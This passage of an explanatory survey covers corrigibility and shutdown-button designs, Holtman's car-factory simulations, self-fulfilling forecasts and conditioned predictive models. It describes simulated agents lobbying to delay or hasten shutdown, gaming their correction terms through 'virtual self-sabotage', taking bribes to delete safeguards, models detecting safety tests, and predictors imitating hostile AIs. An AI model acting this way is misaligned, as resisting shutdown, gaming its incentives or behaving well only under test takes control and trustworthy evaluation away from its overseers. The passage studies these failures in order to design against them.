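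p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the announcement makes that the real probability, so an honest AI could publish 10%. That forecast has an expected score of 0.82 under the quadratic score, a standard proper scoring rule. Announcing that a run is certain makes the real probability 94.6% and raises the expected score to 0.892. The highest-scoring forecast therefore exaggerates the risk and makes a run very likely. A counterfactual oracle has no such incentive, because it gets no reward for a forecast that readers act on.

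Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only self-confirming forecast doesn't have the highest expected score. For questions with two possible outcomes, designers can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. With more than two outcomes, this is impossible. In simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Some training methods, such as repeatedly refitting the forecast to the outcomes of the last one, do lead to self-confirming forecasts or close to them. Those forecasts are accurate, but when a question has several self-confirming forecasts, as with the bank, the AI may settle on a harmful one.

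Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor that does not need erasures. It learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its answers affect neither its reward nor which version of it the developers keep. It treats releasing a forecast as an intervention, so the release changes its beliefs only about the future. It therefore doesn't take a dangerous answer as evidence that earlier oracles gave dangerous answers too. A separate program looks for forecasts that would remain accurate after release, then either chooses one by written rules that people can audit or withholds the answer.

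The predictor must estimate what would follow from forecasts that nobody has released. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They also note that the ideal answer is uniquely defined whenever the question's condition and the data together have a positive prior probability. Their safety theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those with any given training loss and that training does not favour them much. They do not give a complete algorithm for preparing the data.

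Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, rejects the counterfactual question that *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) had recommended. The answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which is the wrong world for anyone who has read it. In the company experiment, this error was the gap between 6 and 7.8. Heitzig thinks that people consult an oracle to be influenced by it, and that the danger lies in letting it choose among several self-confirming answers.

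The proposed oracle therefore gives a set of values, which must contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if people adopted some part of the set as their forecast. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest such set, which the oracle must report. For simple questions, the answer is an interval if higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the values in it. The interval starts at the outcome that would follow if the oracle declined to answer and ends at the self-confirming value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company, the interval is 6 to 10.5, so the counterfactual oracle's answer is one end of it.

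The smallest set can omit self-confirming values. In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success is self-confirming at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and would be 0.4 without a forecast. The smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. A variant that includes all three values spans 0.1 to 0.9, from which the founder learns very little. Both versions also need an estimate of how people would react to every answer the oracle might give. Outcomes follow only the answer it gives, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others.

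## A simulated agent with an undefined correction term, 2019 to 2021

The 2015 correction term is undefined if the agent is certain that someone will press its shutdown button. Holtman ran into this case while testing shutdown designs in a simulator. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first released in 2019) shows what the agent did and proposes a correction term that does not condition on the press.

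### The car factory

The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and takes one action in each.

| Symbol | Action |
|---|---|
| `p` | Build 10 petrol cars |
| `e` | Build 10 electric cars |
| `>` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press |
| `<` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press |
| `0` | Do nothing |

People want petrol cars at first, but later turn against them and press a button to stop their production. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the button press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. Each reward counts for 10% less than it would have one step earlier. If the agent does not lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent's lobbying power is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the button press. The agent has perfect foresight because it plans by running a copy of the program that simulates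 its world.

Holtman records each run as a string of symbols, with `#` for the button press. In the trace `pppppp#eee…`, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, people press the button, and the agent builds electric cars from then on, as the people want.

An agent without a correction term also switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button, but it lobbies beforehand. With a lobbying power of 0.2, its trace is `ppppp>p#eee…`. It gives up one petrol car to lobby in step 6, which reduces its earnings by 2. This delays the press to the end of step 7, because time passes in whole steps, and the agent earns 20 in that step instead of 10. With a power of 1, it lobbies in every step from 6 to 24, so people press the button only when the factory closes.

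### Substituting zero

Holtman adapted the 2015 term to this longer task by calculating the term's two expectations from the step just before the press. By then the agent knows that people are about to press the button, so "no press" has probability zero and the expected utility given no press is zero divided by zero. This happens at every press, because nothing in the factory is random.

The simulator could not continue without a number, so Holtman had it replace any undefined value with zero, a choice whose effect the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary". The agent then lobbied for a later press at every power shown, from 0.2 to 5. With a power of 0.2, it started lobbying in step 2, while the agent with no correction lobbied only once, in step 6.

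The substitution made the agent worse because it removed only half of the correction. The simulator still subtracted the other half, the expected utility given a press, which was still defined. The agent therefore lost most of the utility it would get from electric cars and was not compensated for the petrol cars it could no longer build. The failure was also hard to see, because the agent ran the factory as usual and switched to electric cars after the press.

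Holtman adds that no other constant would create the right balance. The missing value has to make up for the petrol cars the agent can no longer build, and that loss depends on when people press the button. At the simulator's discount rate, the remaining petrol production is worth 173 after step 6, 130 after step 15 and 20 after step 24. A constant that exactly offset the loss from a press after step 6 would be far too large after step 24, so an agent whose factory was about to close would have a strong reason to get the button pressed.

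### Two other correction terms

Holtman next dropped both conditions. The correction is now the expected normal utility of the agent's last action minus that action's expected utility under the post-press rewards, whether or not anyone presses the button. This correction is always defined. The agent does not lobby when its power is 0.2 or 0.5, but with more power it lobbies for an earlier press.

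This happens because the calculation goes back one step and counts the agent's last action again. If the agent built nine petrol cars in that step while lobbying, they are worth 18 under the normal rewards and −18 under the post-press rewards. The subtraction therefore gives the agent a bonus of 18 − (−18) = 36, even though the cars haven't changed and the agent has already received its reward for them. Later rewards count for less, so the agent lobbies if it loses less reward by lobbying than it gains by getting the bonus sooner.

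Holtman's own correction term starts from the moment of the press:

f = V(N) − V(S).

V(N) is what an agent with the normal reward function would earn from that moment on, as measured by that function. V(S) is the equivalent value for an agent with the post-press reward function. The simulator calculates each value by giving the agent the corresponding reward function and working out what would follow, so it does not have to divide by the probability of a press or of no press.

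After step 6, V(N) is 173 and V(S) is 86.5, so the correction is 86.5. The agent also earns 86.5 from electric cars, for a total of 173, exactly what it would have earned without the press. After step 24, the correction is 10. The table shows the step after which people press the button under each design.

| Lobbying power | No correction | Undefined value set to zero | Conditions dropped | Holtman's term |
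|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | Never | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | Never | Never | 1 | 6 |

### The gambling test

Holtman also simulated the 2015 example of an agent that builds an arm to press its own button. In step 3, the agent can build the arm for free and then gamble. If it wins, it builds 20 cars in that step. If it loses, it builds none and the arm presses the button. The simulation switches off lobbying and varies the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7.

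The agent with no correction gambles only when its chance of winning is 0.7. If it loses, it misses out on three steps of petrol production as well as the cars from step 3, so it needs a chance of about 0.69 to break even. The agent with the 2015 term gambles every time, even when its chance is 0.3 and gambling produces an average of 6 cars instead of 10. Its expectation given no press is defined here because the button stays unpressed if it wins, but conditioning on no press excludes every loss.

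The agent with Holtman's term refuses the bet at 0.3 and 0.4, is indifferent at 0.5, and gambles at 0.6 and 0.7. It decides by the bet's real odds and ignores the arm. But when it gambles, it builds an arm that may press its button, which violates the requirement that an agent have no incentive to cause a press. Holtman's remedy is to make the arm costly and let the agent place the same bet without it.

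Other small side effects can decide what an indifferent agent does. In another run, the agent could press or disable the button in step 3. It did so if that would raise the step's production by 1%, but left the button alone if pressing or disabling it would lower production by 1%.

### From the factory to real systems

These runs show that an undefined term can occur in a working program and that a plausible default can bring back the behaviour the term was meant to prevent. They don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. An agent that learns from experience might think a press 99% likely, and the expectation given no press would then be defined. The factory also allows only one kind of manipulation, whose strength Holtman sets by hand. Holtman reproduced the failures already known from 2015 mainly to check the simulator.

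The simulated agent also has exactly the reward function that Holtman wrote. When Holtman announced the paper online, a commenter objected that developers cannot choose a trained machine learning model's utility function so precisely. Holtman agreed that training might not preserve the indifference exactly, and preferred to add the correction as a layer on the agent after training. The commenter replied that the model might be too opaque for this, might act dangerously during training, or might learn to disable the layer. Holtman answered the last point by noting that the layer also gives the agent an incentive to keep the layer intact, but this depends on the agent actually maximising the corrected reward.

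### What Holtman proves

The proofs cover worlds far more general than the factory, including ones with random events. They show that the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of its normal rewards before a press, and exactly like a maximiser of the post-press rewards afterwards. They rest on three assumptions:

- The agent always chooses an action that keeps its reward function intact, and nothing else in the world changes that function.
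- The rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent carries.
- The rest of the world also behaves the same whichever reward function the agent carries.

As with the 2015 term, the agent's next action cannot change the correction. The post-press utility cancels, leaving V(N), so before the press, a future with a press is worth as much as one in which the agent carries on as normal.

This agent also has a reason to protect its post-press reward function, which the 2015 agent lacked. If it damages that function, it will earn less than V(S) after a press, but the correction will still subtract the full V(S). Holtman's proof of this incentive assumes that a press has a positive probability. If the agent is certain that nobody will ever press the button, the damage does not reduce its expected utility.

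The incentive covers the reward function but not the equipment the agent will need after a press. In one simulation, the agent could save its electric car production from a later breakdown by giving up a single petrol car. It did not do so, and after the breakdown it could build nothing useful. Holtman fixed this by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the post-press rewards could no longer earn at least 5.

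The design also depends on the agent keeping its reward function intact. Holtman simulated a visitor that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote too many resources to protection against remote dangers and give in to threats with little credibility.

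The proofs do not rule out the agent pressing or disabling the button, so designers have to ensure that the agent would lose a lot by taking either of these actions and avoid rewards that favour either one.

### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman could not complete the proof without the third assumption, and so asked what an agent could do if that assumption were false. Holtman concluded that it could build a device to read the agent's reward function and stop electric car production if that was the post-press function.

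The device never goes off in the real factory, because the real agent has a combined reward function that covers both cases. But the simulator calculates V(S) for an agent that has only the post-press function. The device stops this simulated agent from building electric cars, so V(S) falls. After step 6, it could fall from 86.5 to zero. The correction would then be 173 instead of 86.5, and the real agent would expect 259.5 from a press instead of 173.

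Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In the simulation, the agent builds the device and then lobbies for an earlier button press so that it collects the extra reward sooner. The agent benefits from lowering a value that its correction subtracts, as the 2015 agent did when it wrote careless software for heavy machinery.

One repair is to shield the agent's computer and surround it with noise, so that no device can read the reward function. Holtman finds this unsatisfying, partly because an agent that is wrong about physics might build a device that could never work. It would still expect the extra reward, since its own predictions determine V(S). A better repair leaves the combined function in the imaginary agent and changes only how the calculation scores its actions, so the device reads the same function in both cases. With this version of the term, the proof needs only the assumption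 that the agent keeps its reward function intact.

### Planning in an edited world

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the correction to an agent whose reward function people can replace at any time. After each replacement, the agent receives what it could have earned under the old function minus what it can earn under the new one. Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change. It therefore doesn't lobby, but it doesn't prepare for changes either. In the earlier factory simulation, the agent stopped production in step 6 to build a better petrol line, and people pressed the button before it could use the line.

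Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gets the same behaviour without a correction term. The agent learns a model of the real world, edits it, and finds the best plan in the edited version. It then takes the first action of that plan in the real world. For a stop button, the edit removes the button's effect on the agent, so the agent gains nothing by planning to prevent a press. A separate rule makes the real agent stop when someone presses the real button.

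The edited model uses the current reward function at every future step, even if people later enter a new one. Holtman compares this with an agent that plans in an unedited model and can either make 10 paperclips or enter a new function that gives a reward of 10 to the power 10,000 at every step. That agent enters the new function, and would fight people for access even with a 1% chance of winning. An agent that plans in the edited model makes the paperclips, because entering the new function would not change the rewards in that model.

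Like the interventions proposed after the 2015 paper, the edit avoids dividing by zero but requires a model of how people would behave if the button did not work. According to Holtman, an earlier simulation showed people in the edited world attacking the agent because they could not change its rewards. The agent's plans for dealing with that attack then affected what it did in the real world.

The edit also removes only the direct incentive to interfere with the button. In one of Holtman's examples, the agent considers threatening people unless they help it make paperclips, and predicts that the threat will work better if it first blocks access to the button. It might also take the button equipment apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the equipment far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of metal nearby, but accepts that such measures cannot reduce the risk to zero.

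## Predictors conditioned on unlikely events, from 2021

Holtman's planning agent uses a world model that its designers have edited. Users of a language model can't edit what it has learned about the world, but they can state a condition and ask what would follow, which makes the model a conditioned predictor. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed using such a predictor to get better AI safety research than people would otherwise produce.

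They compare a language model to a predictor that learns from camera footage. Its "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as text that has appeared and continues with text that is likely to come next. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post that grew out of Hubinger's mentoring, describes a user who writes press statements and news articles about a sudden worldwide agreement to work on AI safety, adds the title of a paper reviewing the project's first ten years, and lets the model write the paper.

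The condition should make the text useful and safe to read. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the model to predict what people doing research would write, preferably in a world without powerful AIs. They think that text written only by people is likely to be fairly safe, even if the people are unusual, but that text by a future AI might not be.

Users can condition a model only on observations, and the model infers what caused them. In an early test, Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It continued with an essay explaining that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the prompt, referring to a safety research group, it wrote an introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. The new prompt made such a claim more likely, but the researchers could not tell whether the text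 was the model's best attempt at a solution.

### How an unlikely condition changes the explanation

Suppose a user conditions on a text that contains a scientific breakthrough. The predictor gives a probability of one in a million to people writing such a text, and one in a hundred thousand to an AI writing it. By the ratio formula, the probability that an AI wrote the text, given that it exists, is

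0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.000001) = 10/11.

The predictor therefore attributes the breakthrough to an AI ten times in eleven and continues the text accordingly. Both explanations were very unlikely beforehand, but only their ratio affects the result of the division.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from an AI. As AI improves, a predictor asked for excellent work becomes more likely to predict an AI's work.

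This is dangerous if the AI is hostile. Such an AI might publish a fake solution to the alignment problem because it expects people elsewhere to ask their predictors for a solution. The predictor doesn't have to be as capable as the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who tries hard to act as a hostile superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should trust.

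*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that a hostile AI, if one exists, can bring about any condition the user might choose. A stranger condition then makes the human explanation less likely without reducing the probability of the hostile one. The table shows the result if the predictor gives a hostile AI a probability of one in a hundred thousand.

| Probability that people would bring the condition about | Share of answers from a world with a hostile AI |
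|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% |

As the condition becomes less likely, the share approaches 100%. The failure is hard to notice because the text still reads like research by people. The predictor has not made a mistake, since a hostile AI is the better explanation given its beliefs.

The post derives a minimum probability for a condition, equal to the odds of a hostile AI multiplied by the odds that the user's best alternative plan succeeds. If the alternative has a 10% chance of success, its odds are 1 to 9, and the minimum in this example is about one in 900,000. The breakthrough is slightly too unlikely to be worth asking for, because only 9% of the answers would come from a world without a hostile AI, compared with the alternative's 10% chance of success.

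The same reasoning shows when asking a predictor is better than carrying out a plan. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of working, and the predictor gives a 90% probability to a world without a hostile AI. If the user conditions on the plan having worked, the answer comes from such a world with probability

0.9 · 0.1 / (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.47.

That is much better than 10%, if every answer from such a world is a success and the real world contains no hostile AI. But if the predictor assigns a probability of at least 50% to a hostile AI, asking is never better than carrying out the plan.

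### Making the human explanation more likely

Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding conditions that make powerful AIs less likely. The predicted world could include a disaster that destroys chip factories, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive, without either having to happen in reality.

How well this works depends on the probability the predictor assigns to a hostile AI already existing. Suppose that nearly all of the one-in-a-hundred-thousand probability comes from AIs that people might build in the next few years, and only one in ten million from an AI that already exists in secret. A nuclear war, with a probability of 1%, would prevent the new AIs without affecting the research. The human explanation now requires both the war and the breakthrough, so its probability falls to one in 100 million. The secret AI can fake the evidence for both, so its probability stays at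 one in ten million. The predictor again attributes the breakthrough to an AI ten times in eleven. If the secret AI's probability were one in a billion, the share would fall to one in eleven.

Training the predictor only on older text would lower the probability of a secret AI, because powerful AIs were less likely to exist then. But it would also limit what users can ask about. If developers keep the recent data and users ask about an altered past, the condition contradicts the training data. For example, text up to 2022 records no nuclear war in 2020. If a model trained on that text is given the condition that there was one, its output might fit a different history, but it might also fit a work of fiction or a world where an AI has falsified the record.

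Another remedy is to split a problem into several questions with more likely conditions. Suppose a plan has two independent steps that each have a 1% chance, and the predictor gives a 90% probability to a world without a hostile AI. By the formulas in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, asking for both steps at once gives a safe answer 0.09% of the time, while asking about each separately gives two safe answers 0.7% of the time. For plans whose steps are more likely, a single question can be safer.

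Each extra question is also another chance to receive a hostile answer. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile answer in 100 questions is 63%. Hubinger and colleagues also warn against putting one answer into the next prompt, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research taking a year.

They consider several other remedies:

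- Users could accept only proofs that a computer can check, but most useful answers don't take that form.
- They could condition on everyone building AIs by a safe method, which requires knowing roughly what such a method would be.
- Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data in the hope that the model never predicts any. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a hostile AI could still get people to write what it wanted.

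Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning cannot safely produce work beyond what any group of people could do. Within that limit, they advise asking for no more than the model can produce. A user could try less and less likely conditions and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without benefit.

A predictor might also conclude that its data comes from a simulation, whose operators could make anything happen next. The probability it assigns to this sets a second limit on how unlikely a condition can safely be. Predicting the past does not lower that probability. Even when the condition is a random event, like the one that hides a counterfactual oracle's answer, the predictor may infer that someone tampered with the device that generates the random number. This is because the user can condition on seeing the number that triggers the event, but not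 on that number being truly random.

### Why a language model always answers

An ideal predictor has no answer to a question whose condition has probability zero. A language model answers anyway. It writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a score z for each possible next token. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i given the text so far) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

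The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability after any text. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even an absurd text has a positive probability, which means the distribution has full support.

The model doesn't use the ratio formula to answer a prompt either. It calculates next-token probabilities directly from the text so far, without dividing by the probability of the prompt. Rounding can turn a token's probability into zero, which stops the model from writing that token, but the model can still condition on a prompt that contains it. In effect, conditional probability is basic for the model, as Popper and Rényi treated it, and training has to supply the values.

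Training determines a model's conditional probabilities only for prompts like those in the data. The usual training loss adds up the model's errors on each next token, so a context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A context that never occurs has a weight of zero, so two models can give opposite answers to it and have the same loss. The model's answer then depends on how it generalises from other contexts, and the output doesn't show whether an answer was determined by training in this way.

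Predictions about the future are an example, because all the training text comes from the past. Given a date in 2050, a model might predict what people will write then, or what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2050. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022. The pattern was not consistent, since it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They leaned towards thinking that the model treated text about the future as fiction, but were not confident.

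One proposal is to train on text in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. Developers could also label every training document with its true date and web address, so that users could later put a future date in the label. Training might otherwise not determine what the model predicts for a future date, and these changes make that condition more like those the model has seen.

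### Prompts that look like prompts

Another possible explanation for an implausible text is that someone wrote it to see how a model would respond. The training data probably contains examples of prompts, so the model can recognise them. It might then predict how the user would have continued the prompt instead of what would follow if the condition were true.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can hide from a capable model that it is reading a prompt. Some things are much easier to check than to produce, such as the prime factors of a huge number, so a model may be able to spot a fake even when nobody could have made a better one. They would rather have a model that knows it is reading a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the condition held. They expected developers to work on building such a model anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is not very useful.

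The same problem arises in safety tests, which often describe situations that are rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of a model's conversations are tests, and a particular temptation to misbehave appears in one test in 1,000 but only one ordinary conversation in a million. When that temptation appears, the probability that the conversation is a test rises from 1% to about 91%. A model that behaves well only when it expects a test would then behave well about 91% of the time.

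Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of "test awareness" by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem as evidence that models have begun to detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. They also cite a 2026 paper reporting that language models recognise when researchers apply random noise or dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network, to the models' internal activity. They take this as a possible sign that models can detect training. More realistic tests make detection less likely, but a situation would have to be as common in real use as in testing to give no clue that it is a test.

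### Conditioning on a high score

Conditioned predictors can also choose actions. Using records of past episodes, a model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the episode's eventual return, which is its total reward. The user then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. Researchers proposed this in 2019, and the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system built on the same kind of network as language models, made it popular.

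If β(a) is how often action a appears in the record and g is the return the user asks for, an ideal model takes action a with probability

β(a) · P(g given a) / P(g).

Suppose action A always returns 5, action B returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, and both appear equally often in the record. Conditioned on a return of 10, A has probability 0.5 · 0 / 0.05 = 0 and B has probability 0.5 · 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. An agent asked for 10 therefore always takes B, which returns −8 on average. Conditioning excludes the episodes in which B returned −10, as it excluded the losing tickets for the 2015 agent with the lottery. Asking for 12 gives 0/0, because no episode ever returned 12. A neural network still picks an action in that case, but the record does not determine which.

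Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar gambling task with three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. Of the episodes that paid 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from a gamble with an average return of −2.5. An agent that copies the actions in these episodes earns −0.17 on average, and more data does not help.

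They prove that the method can reliably reach a goal only if the probabilities of what happens after each action are the same in the episodes that reached the goal as in all episodes. The theorem covers only goals with positive probability in the record.

Their repair, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups so that an episode's group reveals how the agent behaved but not how lucky it was. One network assigns the groups, a second learns to predict the environment's next state from them, and the first learns to make that prediction harder. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average return. In the example with A and B, every episode with B gets the label −8 and every episode with A gets 5. An agent conditioned on the label 5 takes A, but conditioning on 10 now means conditioning on an event with zero probability.

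Paster and colleagues compared the methods on tasks where the best possible average score was 1. In their gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0 and the Decision Transformer scored −0.02. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57, and a method that estimates the value of each action scored 0.70. The agent that conditioned on returns did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. ESPER requires a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with how it groups the episodes.

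Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show how the error depends on the probability of the return. Let α be the smallest probability, from any starting situation, that a recorded episode reaches the requested return. Let ε be the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, and let H be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the agent subtracts each reward it receives from the return it still asks for, its average return falls short of the request by at most

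ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

When ε is zero, the bound is also zero, however small α is. In a world without luck, an agent with unlimited data can repeat even a very rare success. When ε is positive, the bound grows without limit as α shrinks.

In one example, a safe action pays 1 − ε, and a gamble pays 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, an agent conditioned on a return of 1 takes the gamble and earns 0.01 on average instead of 0.99. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix this, but sometimes no target return works. Suppose a good action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and was taken in 1% of recorded episodes, while a bad action pays 1 with probability 0.01 and was taken in the other 99%. Each action then accounts for half of the successful episodes, so an agent conditioned on a return of 1 chooses each half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

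Limited data makes rare returns even harder to use. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an H-step task in which nothing is random after the start, yet learning a good policy by conditioning on returns requires on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, or 10 billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each action avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different episodes. They confirmed these weaknesses in experiments with neural networks on simple problems and standard datasets. They conclude that conditioning on returns is unlikely to be a general solution, although it is promising when the environment is deterministic and the data is good.

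*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this method, for tasks with several objectives and with a target return for each. Because these returns lie in a continuous range, the formula divides by a probability density, and it again gives 0/0 if that density is zero at the target return.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Pedro Ortega and colleagues showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that a model that acts by predicting its next action can also mistake that action for evidence about the task. They call this a delusion, and it arises when the people whose behaviour the model learned from knew something the model does not.

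Suppose a model learns from the records of a doctor who treats two equally common diseases. The doctor learns from a test which disease each patient has and always gives the right drug, and the patient always recovers. The records omit the test results. The model gives a new patient drug 1 with probability 0.5, because the doctor gave it half the time. But everyone in the records who received drug 1 had disease 1. Once the model has given drug 1, it therefore assigns probability 1 to the patient having disease 1, even though it chose the drug without information about the disease.

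If the patient doesn't recover, the model is then conditioned on "drug 1 and no recovery", a combination that never occurs in the records. The ratio formula gives 0/0, and a neural network produces an answer that the training data does not determine. That answer may well be drug 1 again.

The fix is to treat the action as an intervention, so that giving drug 1 is not evidence about the disease and both diseases keep a probability of 0.5. If drug 1 cures only disease 1 and the patient doesn't recover, the model infers that the patient has the other disease and switches to drug 2. This requires a causal model. *Shaking the foundations* also explores a way to train a model to do this, in which a teacher supplies the actions an expert would have taken in the model's place, while the model learns to predict observations from what actually happened. Ordinary conditioning causes no delusions when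 there is no hidden information of this kind, which the paper says is probably close to true in many practical domains.

A language model also conditions on its own output, because each token it writes is added to its input. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, which ended by saying that an AI had written it. When they asked the model to name the author at the start of the article instead, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have detected signs of AI authorship in the text it had already written, although its fine-tuning or the placement of the author line at the end could also explain the difference.

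If a model becomes certain that it is predicting its own output, any continuation it writes is correct, because that continuation is its output. The prediction task then has no unique solution, just as any value of q satisfies 0 = q · 0.

### The formal guarantees of Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor as part of a design called Scientist AI. The predictor treats its own published forecasts as interventions, which prevents this kind of delusion. It also changes what users can condition on, because its training data separates facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records that someone made a claim. If a web page claims the Earth is flat, the data records that the page made the claim, without treating the claim itself as fact.

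A user could therefore condition on the statement that people wrote the breakthrough, instead of on a text that suggests it. In the earlier example, this rules out the AI explanation and leaves a condition with a probability of one in a million, so the ratio formula is defined. This approach works only if the predictor interprets the statement as the user does. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is likely, because one shared meaning explains many different records more simply than several hidden ones. They present this shared interpretation as an assumption to test, and accept that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

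This predictor does not indicate when a condition is impossible either. The ideal answer is undefined when the condition is impossible, but the trained predictor gives every question a number strictly between 0 and 1. Bengio and colleagues require the ideal answers to be the unique goal of training, but this requirement can only apply to questions that have an ideal answer.

They also prove that unjustified confidence, such as giving a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal answer is below 90%, becomes rare. If the predictor converges to the ideal answers on the questions people ask, the share of questions with such errors goes to zero as training continues. But a small share can still include every question of a certain kind. If one question in a million concerns a bizarre condition, the predictor could be overconfident about all of those and still have an error rate of only one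 in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may still be overconfident on some questions after any finite amount of training, and recommend extra caution where safety is critical.

A separate guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it, then compares the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0 the log-odds are minus infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by raising any probability below a small limit to that limit before they define the overall risk. Changes below the limit therefore don't affect the comparison. With a limit of one in a million, an answer that raises the risk from one in a billion to one in ten million appears to make no difference.

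Small risks can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases add, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A guardrail that only checks whether each answer adds less than 0.02 would release them all. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the total increase from even the ideal predictor's answers stays within an acceptable limit.

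With that assumption, it is easy to show that the trained predictor approaches the ideal one in the limit and becomes as safe. The main theorem is meant to cover every step of training before then. Under this theorem, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C · R. If predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share.

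Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power −20,000. This figure depends entirely on independence, which the theorem does not assume. If one false belief caused all the errors, the share could be as high as 1%. That belief might be that a hidden hostile agent is behind the data, a case they also mention.

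R is also a probability conditional on a very unlikely event. It includes the share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors whose loss happens to be as low as a trained predictor's. Random settings would almost never produce such a low loss, so nobody can measure this share by sampling untrained predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors at a given loss instead. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

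## Shutdown designs since 2023

A 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum for AI safety research, proved that no agent can always meet two conditions that designers of shutdown buttons tend to want. The proof does not rule out a safe button, but every later design has to drop at least one of the proof's assumptions.

### Two conditions that conflict

Let U be the utility function the agent should pursue, and P an event it should not try to influence, such as a press of the button. The conditions are:

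- Weak indifference: if action A has a higher expected utility than action B given P, and also given that P does not happen, the agent prefers A. An agent that preferred B would be paying to change the probability of P.
- Sane pure bets: if A and B give P the same probability and A has the higher expected utility overall, the agent prefers A.

In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one will win. The agent can profit by betting on the winner but should be indifferent to who wins. A courier carries the agent's bet to one of the two countries. He is a pacifist and will probably persuade the king there to surrender, so the country he visits wins only 10% of the time. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

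| Courier goes to | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
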